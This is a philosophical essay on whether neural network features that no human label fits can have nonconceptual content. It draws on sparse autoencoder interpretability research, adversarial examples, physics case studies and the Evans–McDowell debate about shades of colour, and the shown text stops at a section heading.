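# Nonconceptual content and neural network features that match no human concept

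## Features, labels and concepts

A state has nonconceptual content when the creature or system in that state lacks the concepts needed to specify what the state represents. The philosopher Gareth Evans introduced the notion into analytic philosophy in 1982. Since then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), philosophers have applied it to perceptual experience, early visual processing and the behaviour of infants and animals. Opponents of the notion hold that a creature can represent the world only in ways its concepts allow.

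Artificial neural networks supply a newer kind of case. Researchers find units and patterns of activity inside these networks that respond to some inputs and not to others, often finely and reliably. They try to describe each one in a word or phrase, but sometimes nothing they can think of fits. Before asking whether such a unit or pattern still represents something, we need to know what the researchers have found, how they name it, and what it would take for a human concept to match it.

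### Activations and directions

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers called activations, one for each unit, or neuron. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, computes such a list for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. A list of d numbers is also a point in a space of d dimensions, and researchers mostly think of activations this way.

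Researchers began with single neurons. Labelling a neuron "blue" works when its activation is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and when changing that activation by hand shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. But many neurons respond strongly to several things that people see as unrelated. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describe the usual remedy, which is to look for directions instead of neurons. Write h(x) for the activations that an input x produces, and φ for a direction, which is another list of d numbers. The strength of the feature φ on that input is approximately the dot product of the two lists:

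a(x) = φ · h(x) = φ₁h₁(x) + φ₂h₂(x) + … + φ_d h_d(x)

In a layer with only two neurons, a feature might have the direction φ = (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (3, 4) give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the feature is strongly present. Activations of (4, −3) give 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, so it is absent, even though the first neuron is more active than before. A feature that corresponds to a single neuron is the special case in which φ has a one in one place and zeros everywhere else.

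The common explanation for why networks use slanted directions is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer encodes many more features than it has dimensions. Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another in d dimensions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, so a network can encode extra features with some interference between them. Each neuron then takes part in many features, which would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis because polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are no more features than neurons. They also regard the idea that features are straight directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have found representations that take other shapes.

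### Sparse autoencoders

Somebody still has to find the directions. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network whose only job is to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active units at a time. Researchers call those units latents. For an activation vector h, latent i computes

zᵢ = σ(rᵢ · h + bᵢ)

and the autoencoder's reconstruction of h is

ĥ = c + Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ

Here rᵢ and wᵢ are directions that the autoencoder learns, bᵢ and c are learned constants, and σ is a function that sets most of the zᵢ to exactly zero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the classic training objective, which in this notation reads

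loss = ‖ĥ − h‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activity, so a larger λ leaves more latents at zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the K largest latents on each input. The number of latents can exceed d because the aim is not compression. The latents need to cover the many topics in a large body of text, even though one sentence touches only a few.

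Each latent has two directions. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe rᵢ as the direction the latent reads from and wᵢ as the direction it writes to. They note that most earlier work identified the feature with wᵢ alone.

Neither term of the loss rewards a latent for matching any human concept. Researchers have found that many latents do match one, and among the first they reported were latents for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Liu and Deng object to the habit of assuming that every latent has a semantic explanation of this kind. They point out that a latent can precisely steer which earlier tokens the model draws on without corresponding to any recognisable word in the input or output.

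### From feature to label

After training, a latent has an index number but no name. Liu and Deng list one, number 2250 at layer 27 of the language model Gemma 2 9B, that pushes the model towards the tokens "trust", "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". A person might label it "trust or the lack of it". There are far too many latents for people to label by hand, so researchers use another language model to do it. The method goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), which used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for every neuron in GPT-2.

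Researchers first record a latent's activation at every token of a large body of text. They then show the labeler, a person or a model, the passages where the latent activates most strongly, with the activating tokens marked, and usually some passages of middling strength. The labeler writes a short phrase as the label, typically 10 to 20 tokens long according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that the strongest passages are often so alike that the labeler picks up on a surface pattern they happen to share, so the paper's procedure adds passages drawn at random from the rest of the latent's activation range. The procedure also lets the labeling model answer "Uninterpretable" when it sees no consistent pattern it could describe, so that it doesn't have to guess.

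To test the label, the original method has a model read only the label and some fresh text, then predict how strongly the feature will fire at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Correlation ignores scale, so a label can score 1 even if every prediction is half the true size. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares this simulation score with three newer ones. Detection tests whether the scorer can separate passages that activate the feature from passages that don't, and guessing scores 0.5. Fuzzing tests whether the scorer can tell if the right tokens are marked. Purity measures whether the feature's high activations occur only for the concept in the label.

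*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes how SAEBench, a test suite for sparse autoencoders, scores the labels given to latents. For each latent, the procedure collects 12 passages around its highest peaks, 7 more sampled in proportion to activation, and 10 at random. A labeler sees 15 of the first two kinds and writes a label. A judge then gets the label and 14 passages the labeler didn't see, the 4 left over and the 10 random ones, and lists those in which it predicts the latent will fire. The score is the fraction of the 14 it classifies correctly. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that lists nothing scores 10 out of 14, or 71%, so a fairly high score can mean very little. The scores are also unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues found that choices such as which text to sample affect them more than the type of autoencoder does.

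All of these scores measure how well a phrase predicts when a latent fires. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) calls this an indirect measurement of the latent itself, which matters most when the score is low. A low score doesn't show whether the labeler wrote a bad phrase and another would do better, whether the inputs that excite the latent have nothing in common, or whether they share something for which nobody involved has a word or a concept.

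### Vehicle and content

So far "feature" has meant something inside the network, but researchers also use the word for something in the world. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects examples from well-known interpretability papers in which features are sometimes curve detectors in a network's early layers and sometimes the dog's head or the colour red in the picture. Philosophers call the physical or computational item that does the representing, such as a neuron's activity or a direction in activation space, the vehicle. They call what it represents the content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that this distinction separates two lines of research that are easy to confuse, one on what models represent and the other on which parts of them do the representing.

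A feature is best understood as a vehicle, because this leaves open what, if anything, it represents. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a direction that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and by manipulating it produced a chatbot that brought up the bridge in every answer. The direction is the vehicle, and researchers can specify it to any numerical precision. The bridge is the obvious candidate for its content. When no label fits a feature, researchers can still specify its direction just as precisely, and only its content is in doubt.

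A state's content also determines when the state is accurate. Suppose the bridge direction fired at a photograph of some other red suspension bridge. This would be a mistake if the direction represents the Golden Gate Bridge, but not if it represents red suspension bridges in general. The direction fires in both cases, so a list of the inputs that activate a feature does not alone show which activations are errors. Identifying the errors also requires a theory of content, which is an account of which facts make a state represent one thing rather than another.

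### What it takes to have a concept

Interpretability researchers disagree about what a concept is, which affects whether a feature without a label can correspond to one. Peng and colleagues take a concept to be a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, and they specify concepts through natural-language descriptions, so on their view a feature that no description fits corresponds to no concept. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts and that need not have a natural human description. Under this definition, the same feature may correspond to a concept that humans lack. (Their usage is not quite consistent, since they also use "feature" for representations that correspond to human-interpretable concepts.) Peng and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering "unknown" concepts,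 by which they mean that the researcher did not know beforehand which concept would answer the question. The concept itself may be a familiar one, such as surprise.

Philosophers tend to ask what it takes to have a concept. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's treatment, concepts are abstract constituents of thoughts, and mastering one is a psychological achievement. Philosophers disagree about how much mastery requires. On the most minimal view, a thinker has the concept of an F if she can tell Fs from things that are not F. A mushroom picker who always leaves death caps in the ground would then have the concept of a death cap, even if she can say nothing about them. On a richer view, she must also appreciate the grounds for calling something a death cap, such as the white gills and the cup at the base of the stem. On the most demanding view, she must be able to justify the judgment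 and defend it.

Any network with a feature that reliably separates its inputs passes the minimal test, so on that view it has a concept of whatever the feature separates, and the feature's content is conceptual for the network. On the demanding view, a feature alone could never amount to a concept, because a direction in activation space cannot justify anything. Likewise, if discrimination is enough for having a concept, then evidence that infants and animals represent the world is already evidence that they do so conceptually.

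Evans proposed a different kind of test, the generality constraint, which says that someone who has a concept can combine it freely with their other concepts. In the formulation that *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) discusses, someone who can think that a is F must have the conceptual resources to think that a is G, for every property G of which she has a conception. She can also think that b is F, for any b she can think about. For example, someone who can think that Fido is wet and that the cat is asleep can also think that the cat is wet. The strong form of the constraint is contested, and *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for it and defends a weaker version. The constraint can still exclude some representations. Developmental psychologists credit infants with a system that divides the visible scene into lasting objects. If that system works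 only within its own domain, its representations cannot enter into thoughts about anything else, so they fail the constraint and any content they have is nonconceptual.

A network can add any direction to any other, but that isn't enough for its features to combine in Evans's sense. The sum of the directions for red, blue, square and circle is the same for a red square beside a blue circle as for a blue square beside a red circle, so it doesn't specify which shape is red. A network may have other ways of tying properties to objects, and whether a given feature takes part in them needs to be investigated case by case.

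### The conceptual constraint

The conceptual constraint is the rule that one may specify what a person thinks or says only with concepts that the person has. Suppose Anna believes that her car is in the driveway. A physicist could describe what makes her belief true in terms of particles, but this would be a bad account of what she believes, because it misses how she thinks of the matter. The Encyclopedia traces the rule's appeal to the ideas that an account of someone's thought or perception should be faithful to how she apprehends the world, and that how she apprehends the world depends on the concepts she has.

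One way to drop the rule entirely is to give up the first idea. Some philosophers identify the content of any belief with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Few believers have the concept of a possible world, so for these philosophers all content is nonconceptual. This position is consistent, but it removes the contrast between conceptual and nonconceptual content that made the notion interesting. The more discussed option keeps the first idea and drops the second for certain kinds of state: perceptions, processing below the level of the person, and the states of animals and infants. Evans's example was the many shades of colour a person can tell apart without having a concept for each. On this view, a faithful account of a state may use concepts its bearer does not have, but not every description is allowed, and Anna's belief about her car is still not about particles.

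The rule concerns the bearer's concepts. When a feature defeats every attempt at a label, the concepts that have run out are the labeler's.

### Unnamed, unlearned, ungraspable

A feature can lack a human equivalent to very different degrees. It is merely unnamed if a phrase describes it but no single word does. For example, Peng and colleagues list a latent labeled "Something that ends in 'it'". English has no word for that class, but it is easy to understand.

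A feature is unlearned if people have no concept for what it responds to but could acquire one. The best analogy comes from human vision. In David Marr's computational theory, an early stage of visual processing registers zero-crossings, which are roughly the places in an image where the rate of change of light intensity peaks, as it does at an edge. Most people have no concept of a zero-crossing, although their visual systems have registered them all their lives, but they could learn it from a vision science textbook. A network's feature could likewise respond to something for which no one has yet developed a concept.

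An ungraspable feature would be one for which people could never acquire a concept. The existence of such features is only a conjecture. Barez and colleagues report that recent work suggests some meaningful computations inside networks may have no faithful description in natural language. One can imagine a feature that fires when a weighted sum of ten thousand small regularities in a text passes a threshold, where no shorter rule picks out the same texts. But a feature with no faithful description might still be graspable, since people learn to recognise many things, such as faces, that they cannot describe. A failed label cannot by itself show that a feature is ungraspable, because labeling would also fail for a feature whose concept people could learn but have not yet learned.

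The unnamed features pose little difficulty. The others raise two questions. The first is whether such a feature has a determinate content, one definite thing that it represents, or whether the facts fit several candidates equally well. The second is whether anyone can fix or state that content, if it exists, without relying on concepts the labeler already has.

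## Evidence that networks use features no human concept matches

These questions matter little if every unlabeled feature matches a human concept that nobody has identified yet. In *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, the philosopher Räz (2022) describes two ways in which activity inside a network may fail to correspond to any concept. It may represent nothing, which is one reading of what happens when a tiny disturbance to an image makes a classifier give an absurd answer. Or it may represent something that people cannot access or comprehend. Räz calls both cases non-conceptual content. Unlike Evans, he means concepts that people lack, not concepts that the network lacks. The term is also odd for the first case, in which nothing is represented. This section concerns features of the second kind, if there are any.

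Räz concentrates on concepts that people can grasp, but one of his criticisms explains why a popular method would miss those they can't.

### Choosing from a fixed list

The method is network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017 to attach concepts to the units of image classifiers. It requires a collection of images in which every pixel carries labels, for example for its colour and for the object it belongs to. For each unit, the researchers mark the parts of the images where its activation is in roughly its top half percent. They then compare these parts with the parts labeled with a given concept, using a score called intersection over union:

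IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one region)

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score exceeds 0.04. Using this threshold, Bau and colleagues found that a network trained only to classify scenes, such as airfields and hangars, had units that detected airplanes.

Räz objects that the labels form a fixed, limited list. If a unit responds to something that isn't on the list, the method can at best return the closest label. He compares this with the "bad lot" argument of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, according to which the best explanation in a limited set may be false, because the true one may not be in the set. People can inspect the regions themselves without using the list, but one region still fits several descriptions. The published version of the paper, *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), gives the example of a network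 that registers a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points out that even the best example units that Bau and colleagues show reach an IoU of only 0.30. If a unit highlights 100 pixels and annotators marked 100 pixels as airplane, an IoU of 0.30 means that about 46 pixels overlap, and 8 overlapping pixels are enough to pass the threshold of 0.04. In the network that did best, only a small fraction of units matched any concept, and only about a quarter of the listed concepts matched any unit, though as many as 37 units matched "airplane".

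Freiesleben also thinks that overlap is not enough for part of a network to represent a concept. He requires that the part be active when the concept applies and that removing it take away the concept's contribution to the prediction. When researchers removed the matched units, accuracy on the relevant class fell by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

Most units match no concept on the list well. This does not show that they respond to features no human concept matches, because a unit can respond to a mixture of things or to a familiar thing that annotators did not mark.

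The same limit affects newer work. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), researchers match the latents of vision models to human-annotated concepts, then change one attribute of an image at a time and test whether the matched latents respond in the right direction. Beyond a moderate number of latents, the responses tended to get worse, which the researchers interpret as a loss of interpretability. They acknowledge that the quality and granularity of the annotations limit how good any match can be. A larger autoencoder might split birds' wings into finer types than any annotator distinguished, and on this kind of test those latents could look much like meaningless ones.

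Features of that sort would only lack a name or, at worst, be ones people have not learned. The same goes for many of the latents that fire on words beginning with a given letter. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines 936 cases and finds that the latent closely matches the letter in only 5% of them, but "the letter near the start" roughly describes the rest.

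### Latents that nobody can explain

Labelers who describe a sparse autoencoder's latent in free text aren't limited to a fixed list of concepts. But a low score for their label still doesn't show whether the label is bad, the latent responds to a mix of things, or the labeler lacks the concept.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* describes a test that doesn't use labels. A language model sees five passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick out the fifth, which activates other latents but not this one. Guessing succeeds one time in five. If the model reliably picks out the fifth passage, the other four must have something recognisable in common, so a poor score for the latent's written label would be due to the label.

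*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies an intruder test to latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. The researchers sampled 150 latents, of which 141 were suitable, and ran 24 to 54 trials on each. Only 61 of the 141 did significantly better than chance, which takes about 14 correct answers in 42 trials, the median number. The researchers count a latent as interpretable only if accuracy is at least 50%, a stricter standard, so at most 61 latents meet it.

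The sample also favoured interpretable latents. The researchers had first looked at latents that fire more often and found that almost none were clearly interpretable, so they moved to a lower-frequency band.

This leaves at least 80 latents, or 57%, for which a bad label is not the explanation, since there was no label. The result doesn't show whether these latents are mixed or respond to a property that the judge could not recognise. A judge that lacks a concept is like someone who cannot hear musical keys trying to find the one piece in C major among four in D minor. He would do no better than chance, and the four pieces would seem to him to have nothing in common.

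A better judge helps only if it has the concept. *C²R* (2026), which evaluates labels for latents in the usual way, checked GPT-5-mini against human raters. The two agreed on 97.3% of judgments, with a correlation of 0.74, and GPT-5-mini's scores correlated between 0.81 and 0.94 with those of the larger GPT-5. This is good evidence that a model can stand in for a person, but it is no evidence about properties that neither can recognise, because both would fail on those.

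A latent can also get a poor label score for more ordinary reasons. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares the latents that are active on a noun with those that are active once an adjective is added. The latents that go silent show a weak but recurring tendency to have the lowest average label scores, possibly because their labels are too broad. If a latent fires on "apple" but not on "green apple", the label "apple" will predict its activity badly, even though humans can fully understand the latent.

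The latent may also correspond to nothing in the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with artificial data built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each activation by adding up about 20 of them, with some directions far more common than others. They then trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, giving each one 3,200 latents and the correct number of active ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%.

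An autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its latents aren't the network's own features. If real networks are like this artificial one, some unexplained latents are products of the autoencoder, and the network's rarer features go unexamined. The 80 protein latents are therefore only candidates for unlearned features.

### Patterns in images that people ignore

A better-known argument for features without human equivalents starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In the most famous one, a classifier correctly labels a picture of a panda, but when noise too faint for people to notice is added, it labels the picture a gibbon with even greater confidence. If noise we can't notice changes the network's label, the network must be relying on something other than what we see.

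In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exploit real regularities, whereas many people had taken them to mean that networks rely on accidents of their training data. Freiesleben and Boge (2024, *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*) both describe the proposal. According to Ilyas and colleagues, images contain patterns that predict the correct class, even in images the network has never seen, but that a minimal change to the image can destroy. They call these patterns "useful non-robust features". Here "features" means patterns in the images, not directions in the network. People don't use these patterns, and they call them fragile only because of how they have chosen to define a small change.

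If this is right, at least some adversarial examples move from one of Räz's categories to the other, because the network is detecting something predictive that people overlook rather than failing to represent something. Räz allows for this, noting that adversarial examples may involve useful patterns or artefacts.

According to Boge, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) divides predictive but inscrutable features into artefacts and patterns that really are in the data but that only non-human processing can detect. Lens flare in a photograph can be a reliable sign that the camera was pointing towards the sun, even though it isn't an object in the scene. A feature might likewise predict well and still be an artefact, so its predictive success alone doesn't show which of the two it is. Buckner also connects these features with Nelson Goodman's "grue", a predicate that applies to green things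 examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. Grue is easy to understand, although nobody would naturally classify emeralds by it.

Boge is sceptical that adversarial examples reveal alien concepts. He cites experiments in which adding simulated snow to an image made classifiers fail, but heavier snow, which hides more of the object, was not generally more likely to do so. A few randomly added pixels can also make them fail. He compares the network to a police officer who lets a wanted man through a checkpoint because the man has put on a little make-up, a mistake we would not explain by crediting the officer with alien concepts. Boge thinks it more plausible that the network has learned correlations between pixel patterns and labels, and that the alteration breaks the correlation.

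The comparison assumes that the change is small for the network as well as for us, but Ilyas and colleagues deny this. If a classifier relies on fine texture, faint noise spread over the whole image may change much of what it relies on. There is also some evidence that the errors are not entirely foreign to people. Boge discusses experiments by Zhou and Firestone (2019) in which people could predict the wrong labels that networks would give to adversarial images. Buckner adds that a classifier has to choose from a limited set of labels, so an answer like "gibbon" may make its processing look stranger than it is. Boge replies that the images in the experiments are a selected subset that happens to fit human recognition and do not account for the full range of failures.

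Freiesleben gives the example of a network that has to tell sweaters from shoes. It could use the features that define the two classes, such as their shapes, or cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It could also use a texture typical of sweaters, which predicts the class very well but which people ignore, probably because other cues are more predictive and easier to see from far away. Or it could use a feature that happens to occur with sweaters in that dataset, such as the background. Bowers and colleagues (2022) report that networks tend to attend to complex textures more than to shape, and to local shape more than to the shape of the whole object.

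A sweater texture is at most a feature that people have not learned. A textile expert might already have a name for it, and anyone with a magnifying glass and enough patience could probably learn to recognise it. Other non-robust features may be harder. Freiesleben regards it as an open question whether people can in principle understand them, while Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, doubt that we ever will. Neither work describes a feature that people tried and failed to learn, which would be the minimum evidence needed to call a feature ungraspable.

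Freiesleben's definition of a human concept makes the evidence harder to sort. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this standard, "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and some hunting concepts from 100,000 years ago may no longer be human concepts. So when he concludes that networks learn non-human concepts, he means concepts that nobody currently uses, including any that people have not learned yet. The communication requirement also excludes from human concepts anything people can recognise but not describe.

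### Cases from science

Whether people can learn what a network has picked up matters more in science, because the network might have picked up something new. Particle physics offers useful tests, since physicists already know many of the properties that ought to matter.

Boge describes a study by Baldi and colleagues (2014), who trained a network to recognise simulated particle collisions that produced a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson. They trained it on low-level quantities, such as a particle's momentum at right angles to the beam, on high-level quantities that physicists calculate from these, such as the mass of a particle that has already decayed, or on both. Adding the high-level quantities to the low-level ones improved the network only a little, so it seems to have worked out much of the same information itself. Simpler methods, including a network with a single hidden layer, gained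 more from the high-level quantities. The network also did worse with the high-level quantities alone than with the low-level quantities alone, so the low-level data must contain something useful that the physicists' quantities leave out. This could be a single property that nobody has a concept for, or scattered detail that any summary would lose.

Chang and colleagues (2018) found a way to test whether a list of known properties is complete. They trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle, the Z′, in simulated collisions. They then removed the information about one known quantity by reweighting the collisions until every value of that quantity was equally common, a procedure they call data planing. When the Z′ interacted equally with particles and antiparticles, removing the information about its mass was enough to reduce the network to guessing. When it interacted unequally, the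 network still did slightly better than guessing until the researchers also removed information about the different angles at which electrons and positrons scatter.

Here the network seems to have used only properties that physicists already had concepts for. Boge notes that flattening one quantity also changes the distribution of others, so the network may have relied on something correlated with the mass and not on the mass itself. Still, the same procedure could provide contrary evidence. If a network kept performing well after researchers had removed every relevant property they could name, they would have shown that it uses some other property, without knowing what that property is.

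Finding out what a network's feature represents requires looking inside the network, and a study by Iten and colleagues (2020) shows why this is hard. They trained a network called SciNet to predict a pendulum's position from its past positions, while forcing all the information through three units. One unit tracked the damping constant in the pendulum equation, another tracked the spring constant, and the third was barely active. Nobody had given the network either concept. However, Boge points out that the researchers could identify what the units tracked only because they already knew which two quantities to plot them against. Iten and colleagues hope that such networks might eventually suggest conceptually different formulations of quantum mechanics, but then nobody would know beforehand which quantities to plot.

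The unexplained protein latents are closer to the quantum case than to the pendulum, because no short equation supplies the candidates. Boge quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who wrote in 2020 that DeepMind's AlphaFold had improved the prediction of protein structures from sequences but had not directly increased our understanding of how sequence and structure are related.

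History suggests that people can develop concepts they lack. In the nineteenth century, Johannes Rydberg found a formula that fitted the measured spacing of spectral lines, although nobody had the concepts to explain it. Niels Bohr later said that the formula was a major influence on his model of the atom. Physics students now learn the concepts that explain it.

### Boge's functional concept proxies

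Boge concludes from these cases that networks have what he calls functional concept proxies. A part of a network is a functional concept proxy for a set of tasks T if it plays the same causal role as a concept in every task in T but fails to do so in at least one task outside T. He does not think that networks have concepts themselves, because he takes concepts to be connected with one another in flexible ways that current networks lack.

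Boge's main illustration is a study by Bau and colleagues (2018) of a network that generates images. When the researchers switched off the units they had matched to trees, trees disappeared from the pictures, so those units did what a concept of a tree would do in someone drawing a landscape. But other units in the same network produced meaningless smudges of greyish violet that regularly appeared in pictures of bedrooms. The researchers improved the pictures by switching those units off. Boge concludes that the network had learned which pixels tend to go together and had no concept of a bed.

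We seem to have a concept for the smudges, since "greyish-violet smudge" describes them well enough. At most, they lack a name. The conclusion that the other units therefore mean nothing either is more contentious and depends on one's theory of content.

A network with proxies can succeed without concepts, even where people with concepts fail. Boge calls the resulting problem the Actually Smart Hans Problem, after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. In the ordinary Clever Hans problem, a network gets the right answers by exploiting cues that won't be present in other data. In the Actually Smart Hans Problem, the cue is real, holds across large amounts of data, and is useful for prediction and discovery, but researchers lack the concepts to recognise it. They would then have successful predictions without understanding why they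 succeed.

Boge argues that networks could easily use features that match no human concept, not that any has been shown to. In the examples where researchers identified what the network had learned, it was something physicists already knew, since otherwise they could not have identified it. A sceptic could object that every feature identified so far matches a human concept. Boge could answer that a feature matching no human concept would not be identified, and that researchers would see only a network that predicts well for reasons nobody can state. Many networks fit that description, but this doesn't show that any of them relies on a property we lack a concept for. They may equally be combining a great many familiar properties in a way that is too complicated to follow.

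### Convergence on human categories

Other evidence suggests that networks and people share some features. The early layers of image classifiers contain edge detectors that closely resemble, and sometimes exactly match, those designed by engineers. Freiesleben lists further cases, including units that respond to wheels and grass, neurons in text classifiers that track whether a text is positive or negative, and neurons in language models connected with space and time. He also argues that transfer learning, the common practice of adapting a network trained for one task to another with little new data, would not work so well if networks learned only accidental features of their original data.

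A more direct test is to choose a human concept and look for it, as Kim and colleagues (2018) did with a method called testing with concept activation vectors. The user collects examples of a concept, such as pictures containing something red, along with random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations that the two sets produce in some layer of the network. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept, and the researchers test whether moving the activations along it changes the network's predictions. They found that one network relied on the colour red to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women.

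Methods that begin with human concepts can show that a network uses those concepts. As Freiesleben notes, they can't show that it uses no others, because one would need examples of a non-human concept to look for it. The evidence for convergence is therefore one-sided.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some convergence. Räz discusses a study of colour words by Zaslavsky and colleagues (2018). Languages differ in how many basic colour terms they have and where the boundaries between those terms fall. Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated the most efficient ways to divide up the colours, given a trade-off between communicating a colour accurately and keeping the system of words simple. The calculated divisions closely matched those of actual languages, with the number of terms depending on where the trade-off is set. If networks also compress their inputs as far as accuracy allows,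 they might arrive at divisions similar to ours.

But the same theory predicts that all the boundaries shift when the number of colour terms changes, so a network with more capacity or different tasks could divide things up quite differently. Räz also warns that researchers dispute whether networks follow this trade-off at all.

Freiesleben and König give reasons to expect less agreement. People share concepts partly because they need to communicate, and classifiers have no such need. A classifier usually has a single task, which it can often do using shortcuts that need no abstract concepts. Some training methods also penalise a network for relying too much on any single neuron, but this counts only against finding concepts in individual neurons, since a direction across many neurons can still represent one. The point about communication applies poorly to language models, which learn from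 text that people wrote to communicate. Language models should therefore share more of our categories than image classifiers or protein models do. The high label scores of their latents fit this expectation, if those scores can be trusted.

### Good labels for untrained networks

There is now reason not to trust automated label scores much. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with randomly set parameters, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the latents from the random copies got label scores similar to those from the trained models, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations about as well. This held over a wide range of model sizes and several ways of randomising.

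A likely explanation is that the text itself is highly structured. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so an autoencoder can find a latent for a particular word or for words that share a piece. A labeler will describe that latent accurately, and the label will predict its activity. All of this can happen even if the network doesn't use the category.

Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem with the autoencoders themselves. They trained autoencoders on the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but fixed some of the components at random values or let them move only slightly from random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on how well single latents pick out known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and on whether editing latents changes the model's output as intended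 (0.73 against 0.72).

A high label score is therefore weak evidence that a network has converged on a human category, because a random network can score as well. The random-network result does not support the opposite view either, because random networks presumably also have latents that no labeler can describe, and these could hardly be concepts beyond human grasp when the network has learned nothing. Both claims need a comparison with a random network. To support the claim that the Boltz-1 latents track properties of proteins that people have not yet learned, for example, researchers would have to show that a randomly initialised copy of the model has fewer such latents or different ones, and that removing these latents from the trained model makes its predictions worse.

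## The view that a state can represent more than its bearer has concepts for

Suppose one of the unexplained Boltz-1 latents passed both of these tests, but no biologist could describe what it responds to. A sceptic could still deny that the latent represents anything, arguing that representing a property requires having a concept of it and that a protein model has no concepts. Philosophers of perception have debated that requirement since the 1980s, mostly using human vision as the example.

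Those who think the requirement holds for perception call themselves conceptualists. Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, states their position as the claim that the content of every perceptual experience necessarily consists entirely of concepts the person has. Nonconceptualists think people can see more than they have concepts for.

### Evans's argument from shades of colour

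Imagine two paint chips in very similar reds, red27 and red29. Someone with no training in colour can see that they differ, though she would call both of them red. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans asked whether anyone really understands the proposal that people possess a separate colour concept for every shade they can distinguish. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. She sees red27 and red29 as different shades.
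2. Her experiences of the two chips therefore differ in content. The first is accurate if the chip is red27 and inaccurate if it is red29.
3. Specifying either content in full takes a concept as precise as red27.
4. She has no concept as precise as that, only coarser ones such as red.
5. So her experience has a content that she lacks the concepts to specify.

The step from 1 to 2 assumes that if a person can tell two things apart by looking, her experiences of them differ in content. Kelly defends this even for the chicken sexers in philosophers' stories, who sort male chicks from female ones while insisting that the chicks look alike to them. He thinks some difference in their experiences must explain how they do it. But he also holds that a feature of a person's experience is no part of its content if she could not notice it even in principle. The step to 5 is contentious too, since some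 philosophers grant that she can have the experience without the concept but deny that its content is therefore of a different kind from a belief's. Conceptualists have mostly attacked premise 4.

### "That shade"

John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that Evans had considered only general concepts, the kind we express with words like "chartreuse". A person looking at a color chip can also think "that shade". This is a demonstrative concept, one that picks something out by pointing to it. It seems to be as precise as her experience, because the chip in front of her determines which shade she means. On McDowell's account, when she goes from seeing the chip to judging that it is red, she moves from a precise concept to a vaguer one. He wants concepts in experience because he thinks an experience can justify a belief only if its content is conceptual.

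Suppose fog slowly clears from around a colour chip while someone looks at it. The chip's colour stays the same but the person's experience of it changes, so a concept that refers simply to the chip's colour would miss the change. Kelly therefore takes McDowell's demonstrative concept to refer to the shade as the person experiences it.

McDowell also sets a condition on having such a concept. He recalls Wittgenstein's example of a man who says "I know how tall I am" and puts his hand on top of his head to prove it. The man has said nothing, because the gesture would fit any height. McDowell concludes that a thought needs some distance from the thing that makes it true, and that a person has the concept "that shade" only if her ability to think of the shade lasts beyond the experience, "if only for a short time". Bill Brewer, who defended a similar view in 1999, accepts a similar condition.

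### Re-identification and colour memory

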